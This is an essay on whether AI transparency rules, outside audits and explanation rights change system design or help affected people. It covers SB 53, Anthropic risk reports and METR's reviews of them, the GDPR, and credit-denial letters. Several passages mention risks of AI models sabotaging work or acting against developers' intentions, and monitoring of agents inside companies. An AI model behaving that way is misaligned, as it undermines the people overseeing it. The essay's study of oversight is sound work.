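Credit scoring is a harder case because the applicants, who suffer most from the errors, aren't the developer's customers and have no contract to cancel. Suppose a developer has to publish its error rate for applicants with short credit histories, and correcting the fault behind those errors would cost $300,000. Its customers are 50 banks, each with a $100,000 contract. If four banks read the figure and threaten to leave, the developer could lose $400,000, so it corrects the fault. If only one bank reads it, the developer risks losing just $100,000 and leaves the fault in place.

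Fung and his colleagues examined 18 such policies. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) reports that they found disclosure often failed or backfired because the information was poor or the organisations found loopholes. New York City's bias audits of hiring software have both problems.

Disclosure rules could also change how a system is built even if nobody reads the disclosures. A developer has to measure an error rate before publishing it, and an engineer who sees a bad result may fix the fault before anyone else hears of it. The rule has this effect only if it requires a measurement the company would otherwise have skipped. It can also discourage measurement, because a company that fears lawsuits has a reason not to measure anything it would have to publish.

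There is little evidence that having to disclose information leads companies to change their models. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that some AI companies set up internal procedures to collect information for the previous year's edition. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, reviewed Anthropic's draft report on the risk of its models sabotaging people's work, and Anthropic revised the report several times during the review. These cases show changes to documents and procedures, but neither shows anyone changing a model because of something they had to write down.

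### Naming companies in public

The best evidence that outsiders can change a design comes from an audit that no law required. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published *Gender Shades*, a test of commercial software that classifies faces in photographs as male or female. They used portraits of members of parliament from three African and three European countries, and named the three companies whose software they tested. In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) repeated the test and added two companies, Amazon and Kairos. The table gives the error rates for darker-skinned women, the group for whom the software did worst.

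| Company | First audit | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Face++ (named) | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM (named) | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Microsoft (named) | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Amazon (not named) | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos (not named) | Not tested | 22.5% |

Raji and Buolamwini found that all three named companies released new versions within seven months, and that their overall error rates fell by between 5.7 and 8.3 percentage points. At the follow-up, Amazon and Kairos, which had not been named, still made about as many mistakes on darker-skinned women as the named companies had at first.

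The comparison has weaknesses. Nobody tested Amazon and Kairos the first time, so they may have been improving too, from a worse start. The researchers didn't choose at random which companies to name. The named companies also knew what kind of photographs to expect, and may have improved more on these than on the faces their customers upload. Still, general progress in the field doesn't easily explain why large gaps remained at the two companies that hadn't been named, so publicity probably caused much of the improvement at the others.

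But the audit had advantages that most disclosure rules lack. It gave one number per group, which any journalist could understand, and ranked competitors on the same test. The companies could fix the fault without giving up the product. The researchers didn't need anyone's permission to run the test, because the companies sold access to their software. Nobody outside a bank can test its scoring model this way. The bank or its supplier would have to do it, and they would be unlikely to choose the most embarrassing test.

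### Giving up the tool

Some organisations may respond to a disclosure rule by dropping the system. The only signs of this in New York are the two employers in Wright and colleagues' study that had, or may have, stopped using their hiring tools there. Two cases are too few to show a trend, and neither proves that the duty to publish was the reason.

Whether dropping the tool is a success depends on what replaces it. Suppose the software recommended women at 0.7 times the rate of men. Women are better off if the recruiters who take over select them at 0.9 times the rate of men, but worse off if that ratio is 0.6. The worse result will probably go unnoticed, because the law doesn't require employers to audit human decisions. An employer that drops the tool only in New York also changes nothing for applicants elsewhere.

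An employer's reason for dropping a vendor matters more for the software's design. If employers leave over a low ratio, the vendor has a reason to improve the ratio, but if they leave because audits are a nuisance, it has a reason to sell a product that falls outside the law's definition.

### What the largest developers publish voluntarily

Disclosure by the developers of the largest models has a longer record. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and other American universities, has scored these companies since 2023. (Foundation models are large models that many products are built on.) A company gets one point for each of 100 indicators it satisfies, such as disclosing the computing power it used for training.

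| Edition | Companies | Average score | Source of the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | 37 | Researchers collected what was already public |
| 2024 | 14 | 58 | Companies submitted reports |
| 2025 | 13 | 40 | Seven companies submitted reports; researchers collected the rest |

Scores rose in 2024 in large part because the researchers asked companies for information. According to Wan and colleagues, companies made new information public on 16.6 indicators on average. The fall in 2025 is harder to interpret because the researchers replaced many indicators and made others stricter, so a company that published the same facts in both years could have lost points.

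The list of companies also changed. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) added four companies, scoring DeepSeek 32, Alibaba 26, and xAI and Midjourney 14 each. Without them, the 2025 average would have been about 49, and the fall would have been roughly half as large. Some companies scored in 2024 were also no longer on the list.

Two signs of decline don't depend on the scoring. The share of companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74% to 30%, and some companies stopped publishing information they had published. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed the computing power, energy and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025.

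How much companies voluntarily disclose seems to depend on who their customers are. The four companies that sell mainly to other businesses scored about five times as high as the rest for disclosing what went into their models, such as data and computing power. One of the four, IBM, scored 95 overall, the highest score in any year. Five of the best-known developers, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that such companies want to avoid a very low rank but gain little from a high one. The greater disclosure by companies that sell to businesses is roughly what Fung and his colleagues would predict, because a business that buys a model has a reason to read the documentation and the power to buy elsewhere.

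Companies were most secretive about training data, computing power, and how people use the models and the effects of that use. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) had already proposed mandatory disclosure of training data. But the Index measures what companies publish rather than how well they build their models. A developer could earn a point by publishing alarming test results even if it changed nothing in response, so IBM's score of 95 is not evidence that its models are safer.

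### What the newer laws require

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, is the first American law to make the largest developers publish their safety plans. Its main duties apply to companies with revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations. These companies must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. With each new model of this size, they must also publish a report summarising their risk assessments and the role of outside evaluators. They must report serious safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. Companies may redact trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but they must describe the kind of information they removed and keep the unredacted version for five years.

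New York's RAISE Act is similar but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. The governor signed it in December 2025, and it is due to take effect in January 2027.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Companies that sign it prepare detailed documentation, but most of it goes to the Commission's AI Office or to businesses that build on the model. The public gets a summary of the training data, which the Act itself requires. For the most capable models, companies also publish summaries of their safety framework and risk reports where this would help to assess or reduce the risks.

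California's law requires developers to publish their own safety standard, keep to it and not make false statements about the risks. It doesn't set the standard itself, so a developer that writes a vague one has less to comply with. The law's effect on design therefore depends heavily on whether outsiders read the documents and object.

Anthropic's risk reports, written under the company's own safety policy, are the most detailed example of such documents. The August 2026 edition is 186 pages long and disclosed an unreleased model more capable than Claude Mythos 5, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). The report covers risks including models acting against their developers' intentions, automating AI research, and helping someone build chemical or biological weapons.

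The company was fairly candid about some of this. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an outside commentary on the company's report, Anthropic raised its rating for two of four kinds of risk, though neither is rated above "low". The company also disclosed a gap that went unnoticed for eleven months in its classifiers, the software that screens for dangerous content. If staff found the gap because they had to write the report, this would be a good example of the internal route, but they may have found it some other way.

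### Checking a published report from the inside

Readers of a risk report normally cannot tell what the company left out. METR has compared two of Anthropic's reports with private information, and these comparisons are an unusual test of whether the published reports gave outsiders an accurate picture.

In its February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of its model Claude Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), the argument relied heavily on a survey of 16 employees. METR's original review (2026) found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no", and that such a survey provided little evidence about the risk anyway. METR agreed with the conclusion only because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model, and would probably have disagreed based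 on the report alone.

The August report dealt with how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. A factor of two mattered because the company's safety policy sets a threshold at the point where it observes or expects progress at twice its fastest sustained earlier rate, plausibly because of AI (Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). The table draws on the side-by-side comparison of the public and private versions in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026).

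| Source | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's public report, August | Significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2" |
| Anthropic's private version | Slightly below 2, more likely too high than too low, but "plausible" that the true figure exceeds 2 |
| METR's calculation from the private version | 1.97 on one leading indicator |
| METR's own assessment, November | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

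The rows don't all measure the same thing. METR's November figure compares the models' rate of improvement on well-specified tasks with the rate from March 2024 to October 2025. But the first two rows come from the same company at the same time, and only readers of the private version would think that Anthropic was at its threshold and might have passed it. Readers of the public version would think it was safely below.

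METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the models it had in July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. The public report was therefore probably right about the danger but too reassuring about the threshold. Because nothing in its wording was clearly false, it would be hard to act against the report under a law that penalises only false statements.

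The report was also out of date when METR published its review on 5 November, because it described the position on 15 July, 16 weeks earlier. If progress had doubled in speed, about 32 weeks of progress at the old rate had happened since then. Cotra writes that in the same week as the review, Anthropic told investors in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but had not seen the unredacted assessment, thought Anthropic had already met it.

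### What inside access adds

METR's assessment in November drew on much closer access to Anthropic than any published report allows. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. They received free use of Anthropic's models but no payment, and they didn't try the unreleased models themselves.

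METR estimated that Anthropic's scores on the main benchmark index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up. An outsider could roughly reproduce the benchmark estimate from public models, but couldn't include the unreleased models, which make a lasting change in the trend more plausible.

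The public still can't check the conclusion. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators write that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic said rival developers could use the confidential details to speed up their own work. It allowed METR to list the kinds of evidence it couldn't discuss, including estimates of algorithmic progress, details of bottlenecks, and forecasts. Readers therefore know that forecasts exist and influenced METR, but not whether they were alarming.

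Anthropic also withdrew one of METR's planned checks during the project, before METR had reached a conclusion. METR was going to examine how the company divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. Outsiders would have learned a good deal from the result about how Anthropic builds its models.

Anthropic's terms for outside reviewers are changing. It had the right to veto publication of *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), but it didn't use the veto or redact anything. Under an agreement announced in October, six METR staff get company laptops, office space and access to internal tools. Dmytro Sizov (2026), reporting on the agreement for the Ukrainian site InternetUA, writes that Anthropic has given up its veto and may redact only narrow categories, such as customer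 data and model architectures, and that METR may tell the public whether it finds a redaction justified. But Anthropic could still redact any non-public information from the November assessment.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not. METR works from a research centre that also hosts staff of AI companies, and it acknowledges that some of its people have strong social ties to such staff. Gyges argues that an accountant with similar ties would have to withdraw from an audit. METR is also small, and Anthropic can end its access. Anthropic has compared the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place in large banks, but a bank can't remove its examiners.

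METR's findings since February partly answer this. It said publicly that one report's evidence was inadequate and that another had probably, or at least possibly, put the company on the wrong side of an important line. A captured evaluator would be unlikely to do that. METR also disclosed that Anthropic had offered a job to a member of the November team, who declined it, and METR had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work. But the point about power still holds, because METR itself notes that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticises redactions. Even an honest evaluator therefore has a reason to soften its criticism.

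Publication and inside access partly make up for each other's weaknesses. Anyone can criticise a public report, but only using what the company chose to include. An evaluator with inside access can find what the company left out, but everyone else then has to trust the evaluator. METR needed both in the August case, because it had to compare the public wording with the private version to show that the public wording was too reassuring.

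### Secrecy, security and cost

Companies have serious reasons not to publish everything. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that some of its safety information could help malicious actors and that some is commercially sensitive. A detailed account of how to get past a model's safeguards against weapons research would be useful to malicious actors as well as researchers.

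Redactions are harder to judge when they are meant to keep information from competitors. Brinsa quotes Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety policy, who accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but argued that the details could show other companies how to make faster progress. If faster progress is dangerous, this is a safety argument as well as a commercial one. But it also gives Anthropic a respectable reason to hide almost anything important about its research, and Anthropic decides what to redact even though it profits from the secrecy.

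One answer is to let officials see the unredacted original. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts the redactions because there might otherwise be no assessment, but suggests that Congress should demand the full version. A regulator with the full text could check both METR's conclusion and whether each redaction was necessary, without revealing anything to competitors. California's rule that companies keep their originals would help if officials asked for them. The public would still have to rely on someone else's judgement, and the government might leak the text.

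Companies can sometimes share more than they say they can. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions, apart from a few marked exceptions. But the report assessed whether AI agents inside the companies might misbehave, and information about that is less valuable to a competitor than details of how a company trains its models.

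Cost is the weakest objection for the largest developers. Two and a half people working for eleven weeks is about half a year of one person's work, plus the time of the staff they interviewed. Even smaller companies can publish a lot. AI21 Labs and Writer are far smaller than Google, but they ranked just behind IBM in the 2025 Index. But answering the Index's questions costs much less than writing 186 pages on catastrophic risk. A hiring-software company with 20 employees couldn't produce a report like that, and it wouldn't have enough work for a team of evaluators. For companies like that, a regulator could run one standard test on every product and publish the results by name, much as Raji and Buolamwini did.

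## Do explanations help affected people challenge decisions?

A regulator who runs a standard test on every lending product can find out which products treat a group of people badly, but the test won't reveal that a bank has put somebody else's bankruptcy in one applicant's file. The applicant would recognise that mistake at once if she knew that a bankruptcy was the reason for her rejection.

Challenges by affected people are a form of oversight because they bring in facts the system lacked. Australia's Robodebt scheme often spread a person's yearly income evenly over 26 fortnights. A student who earned A$13,000 in the first half of the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits, would appear to have earned A$500 every fortnight. Her payslips would have shown the mistake, but the system didn't have them. Challenges can also expose patterns. If forty loan applicants complain that a bank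 counted their debts twice, a regulator has probably found a fault in the bank's software rather than separate mistakes in their files.

### The European right to an explanation

The GDPR lets people ask a company which personal data it holds about them. If software alone made an important decision about them, they can also demand "meaningful information about the logic involved". In most such cases they can ask for a person to step in, give their side and contest the decision. Lawyers argued for years over whether the right to "meaningful information" amounts to a right to have an individual decision explained. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that it does.

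A mobile phone company refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer the court calls CK because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her a bad risk. When CK asked how the firm had reached this rating, it sent her a score and said it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". But this information suggested that her credit was very good, which couldn't explain the refusal. The firm claimed that trade secrets protected the rest. An Austrian court found in October 2019 that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the law, but the city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcement, decided that the firm had done enough, although it had disclosed nothing more.

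CK sued again, and the Vienna court asked an expert what the firm should hand over. The expert listed CK's data, the mathematical formula, the value the firm had assigned to CK for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. To let CK check all this, the expert also wanted a list of scores the firm had calculated by the same rule over twelve months.

The EU court required companies to explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" in a way that lets the person understand which of her data was used. Sending a complex formula or describing every step of the calculation isn't enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The formula would be an accurate explanation, but CK could do little with it. Having a complicated system doesn't excuse a company from this duty. The court suggested that the Vienna judges might accept a statement of how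 much different data would have changed the result.

The words "actually applied" effectively require a faithful explanation, and the court held that Dun & Bradstreet must explain any difference between the result it sent CK and the one that led to the refusal. But CK can't easily check a short explanation in plain words. If a company believes that the information contains trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. The court ruled that an Austrian law generally denying access when trade secrets were at stake was incompatible with the GDPR. The authority or a court can therefore compare the explanation with the information the company provided. This partly meets the objection of Bordt and colleagues that the company controls the explanation, provided that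 the authority has the time and skill to make the comparison.

The GDPR right covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, though since the SCHUFA ruling these can include a credit score that a lender relies on heavily. A bank whose loan officers seriously weigh each score may fall outside the rule, so better human oversight can reduce the explanation a bank owes its applicants.

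A newer EU directive on consumer credit closes most of this gap. SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026) describes its provisions, which have applied since 20 November 2026. Whenever a credit assessment "involves" automated processing, the applicant can ask for a clear explanation, give her view, and have a person review both the assessment and the decision. For now, these rights are more useful to her than Article 86 of the AI Act, which has little practical effect yet.

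### American refusal letters

American lenders must write to rejected applicants without waiting for a complaint, and either give the main reasons or tell them they can request the reasons, whereas an applicant in Europe has to know about her right and use it. According to the CFPB's *Circular 2023-03* (2023), the letters are meant to help prevent discrimination and help people improve their credit or "rectify mistakes made by creditors". This circular and one from 2022 made clear that a lender using AI still had to give specific and accurate reasons, however complex its model.

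The agency withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, according to its list *Withdrawn Guidance*. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that the duty comes from a statute and a regulation and remains in force. *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025), a summary by the consumer law centre NCLC, says the agency withdrew 67 documents at once without questioning the content of any of them. Lenders may now expect fewer checks, but they would be unwise to treat the withdrawal as permission to send vague letters.

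The letters are now less useful as evidence of a pattern. The law firm Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* reports that since July 2026 the regulation has excluded claims of "disparate impact", which rest on a practice's unequal effects rather than on unequal treatment. Even if hundreds of letters showed that a lender's model rejects people for a factor much more common in one ethnic group, that would no longer be enough for a claim under this regulation. In November 2026 the campaign group Better Markets complained that the federal bank regulator's new framework for AI ignores the risk of unfair refusals without clear reasons, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026).

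To correct a mistake, an applicant needs to see the data as well as the reasons. A lender that relied partly on another company's report must name that company so the applicant knows where to look, according to PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026). Colorado's law goes further by requiring banks there, from January 2027, to show customers all the data that AI used to refuse them a loan and give them a way to correct it, according to Crosman's *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (2026). The state's rules also cover loan servicing and debt collection, according to PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026).

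### The smallest change that would have got the loan

The EU court's suggestion to CK's judges closely resembles a counterfactual explanation, which states what would have had to be different for the decision to go the other way. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed it as a way to help people understand a decision, contest it or get a better one next time, without publishing the model. The software looks for the smallest change to the applicant's data that flips the result:

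$$\arg\min_{x'}\max_{\lambda}\; \lambda\,\bigl(f(x') - y'\bigr)^2 + d(x, x'), \qquad d(x,x') = \sum_k \frac{|x_k - x'_k|}{\mathrm{MAD}_k}$$

Here *x* is the applicant's real data, *x′* the altered data, *f* the model and *y′* the score she needs. The first term penalises altered data whose score differs from *y′*, and the software raises the weight λ until the difference is negligible. The second term, *d*, measures how much the data have changed. It divides the change in each feature by the median absolute deviation (MAD), a measure of how much people typically differ on that feature. Without this step, a €1,000 change in income would count a thousand times as much as a one-year change in age.

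Suppose a bank lends to anyone who scores at least 65, and an applicant with an income of €30,000 and debts of €12,000 scores 60. Each extra €1,000 of income adds one point, and each €1,000 less debt adds two, so she would have got the loan with €5,000 more income or €2,500 less debt. If the bank divides each change by the amount applicants typically differ, €10,000 for income and €6,250 for debts, the income change is 0.5 and the debt change is 0.4. The bank reports the smaller change, so it writes to her that she would have got the loan with debts of €9,500.

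This statement is true, since the software checked it by running the model on the altered data, but the statement about her income is equally true. If the software measured typical differences among approved applicants only, and their debts typically differed by €4,000, the debt change would have a size of 0.625 and the letter would name her income instead. The bank can choose which statement to give, much as it can choose the comparison group for a feature attribution. Giving several counterfactuals, as Wachter and colleagues suggest, makes it harder to hide an awkward one, but this helps only to a limited extent because a model with 20 features can have thousands of them.

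Some counterfactuals are useless as advice because the change they describe is impossible, such as becoming ten years younger, or difficult, such as earning €5,000 more. Even if the applicant finds a better-paid job, the model might deduct three points because she is new in it, and she would score 62. A developer can restrict the search for counterfactuals to things people can change, but this would hide the influence of age, which someone who suspects discrimination needs to know about. An explanation designed to help her reapply may therefore be a poor basis for a challenge.

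The advice can also go out of date. If the applicant spends a year paying off €2,500 and the bank raises its threshold to 68 during that time, she will still be rejected despite following the letter's advice in full. Neither the GDPR nor the American rules oblige the bank to honour its earlier statement. The bank could promise to do so for, say, six months and accept some extra risk.

The more serious problem for oversight is that a correct counterfactual can distract from an error. Suppose the applicant earns €36,000 but the bank has recorded €30,000 by mistake. With the right figure, she would score 66 and get the loan. The letter about her debts gives her no reason to check her income, but she would probably spot the mistake in seconds if the bank listed the data it used.

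### What people get when they ask

The GDPR doesn't require companies to publish how many people ask for explanations, or how many decisions they reverse afterwards, so the evidence comes from small studies. For one of these, *Explaining automated decision-making*, Dexe and colleagues (2022) recruited one customer from each of 26 home insurers in Denmark, Finland, the Netherlands, Poland and Sweden. Each customer asked their insurer how it had set the premium, citing the GDPR and without mentioning the study.

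| What the insurer did | Number of insurers |
|---|---|
| Never replied | 2 |
| Replied, but named no factor | 3 |
| Named factors, but didn't explain how it used them | 17 |
| Explained how it used at least one factor | 4 |

One of the better replies from insurers said that customers in areas with little burglary pay less. A typical reply listed data such as age, address and past claims, which a customer could check for errors but couldn't use to judge whether the premium followed from them. Several insurers cited business secrets. A Finnish company replied that the right didn't apply because a price "is not a decision, but an offer".

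That company may have been correct. Dexe and colleagues acknowledge that home insurance premiums may fall outside the GDPR right, in which case some insurers told their customers more than they had to. The customers also made their requests between 2018 and 2021, before the EU court clarified the law. The study therefore can't establish how many companies broke the rules, but it does show that customers got little from an ordinary request.

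People who request access to data may get only an automated reply, or none, unless they send reminders. *Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR (In-)Effectiveness* (2023), a review of research on the law, describes a study of access requests in which 56% of cases needed a reminder before the organisation sent an answer that wasn't automated, and 13% needed more than four.

Explanations made with standard technical methods may not satisfy lawyers either. For *The explanation dialogues* (2025), researchers showed legal experts explanations of a decision on an invented credit application. The experts found them hard to understand and thought they lacked information. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) argues for "justifiable" AI instead. For example, an applicant may learn that her postcode lowered her score by four points, but to challenge the score she also needs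 to know why the bank thinks it is entitled to count postcodes.

### Finding mistakes and winning

The most encouraging evidence is about people challenging the data held on them rather than the models that use it. In a study that the US Federal Trade Commission published in 2012, 1,001 people went through their credit reports with someone to help them. About a quarter found and disputed an error that might affect their credit score, and the credit bureaus changed the report in about four out of five of those cases. About one in 20 participants had a credit score rise by more than 25 points. People can evidently catch mistakes in facts about themselves and often get them corrected. But researchers had asked these participants to look and given them help, so we can't tell from the figures how many people would manage it alone.

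Finding out that a model has treated correct data unfairly is much harder. In an experiment by Binns and colleagues, as summarised by Dexe and colleagues, people judged decisions more just when the explanation showed how the inputs had influenced the result, or what change would have altered it, than when it described a similar case. People may have understood those decisions better, but it could equally be that some styles of explanation make people less inclined to complain.

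*Explaining Models*, a 2019 study by Dodge and colleagues, came closer to testing whether people notice unfairness. In the experiment, 160 people recruited online judged a model's predictions about whether defendants would reoffend. For some defendants, the prediction would have changed if they had been of another race. Participants were more likely to rate these predictions as less fair when the explanation explicitly included this fact. So a counterfactual explanation can expose discrimination if the company includes race in it.

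Participants in both experiments judged decisions about other people. A rejected applicant knows more about her own circumstances and cares more about the result, but she may also think a correct refusal is unfair. To measure whether explanations help, researchers would have to follow real applicants, only some of whom received a letter explaining the decision, and count how many wrong refusals each group got reversed and how many correct ones it challenged unsuccessfully. Legislators need this evidence most, but it is much scarcer than evidence about what people think of explanations.

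### When one case changes the system

Critics object that individual rights put the work of oversight on the people least able to do it. Suppose a bank wrongly rejects 1,000 applicants. If 5% ask for an explanation, half of those understand it well enough to object, and 80% of the objections succeed, the bank corrects 20 mistakes. Those 20 applicants will probably have more education, more spare time and a better command of the language than the rest. CK's dispute over €10 a month was still unresolved more than five years after she won her first court case.

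Defenders reply that a few cases can change practice for everyone, as CK's did when it settled the meaning of the GDPR for the whole EU. Another example comes from the Netherlands, where the government used a system called SyRI, which combined data from tax, benefits and other offices to flag people who might be committing fraud, mostly in poorer neighbourhoods. A group of civil rights organisations and the trade union FNV sued. The government refused to reveal the risk model, arguing that people could then evade it, and didn't automatically tell people that the system had flagged them.

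In February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that the law behind SyRI, a Dutch system for detecting welfare fraud, violated the right to private life. The judges found the system too opaque for anyone to check, including for discrimination against poorer people and migrants. They ruled against it because the state wouldn't provide the information people needed to look for mistakes, not because an explanation had exposed one. The government didn't appeal, and SyRI ended.

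In Idaho, disclosure exposed problems with the formula the state had used to cut the care budgets of adults with developmental disabilities. Officials at first refused to reveal the formula because they considered it a trade secret. The state had to hand it over during the lawsuit, *K.W. v. Armstrong*, and it turned out to rest on badly flawed data. In 2016 a federal judge ruled that the budgets it produced were arbitrary and ordered the state to fix the system.

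These cases support the defenders, but civil rights lawyers brought the Idaho case and organisations led the one against SyRI. None of the cases depended on one person reading a letter and writing back. Robodebt was similar. Many thousands of people received false debt notices and many paid, but the government gave in only in November 2019, when a legal aid service took Deanna Amato's case to court. Six months later it promised to refund about 470,000 debts. Amato's case helped far more people than individual complaints had, but only after the scheme had run for more than three years.

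A few cases also cannot correct faults that affect only one person. If a bank has recorded an applicant's income wrongly, a judgment about someone else will not correct it. For individual mistakes like this, the most promising rule is one like Colorado's, especially if the bank must send the data with every refusal, so that applicants do not need to know the law or ask twice. For faults that affect many people, an applicant's best chance is an organisation that can collect many refusals and take the strongest cases to court. The GDPR already allows non-profit groups to complain and sue on behalf of people who authorise them, but each country decides whether the groups may act without that authorisation.
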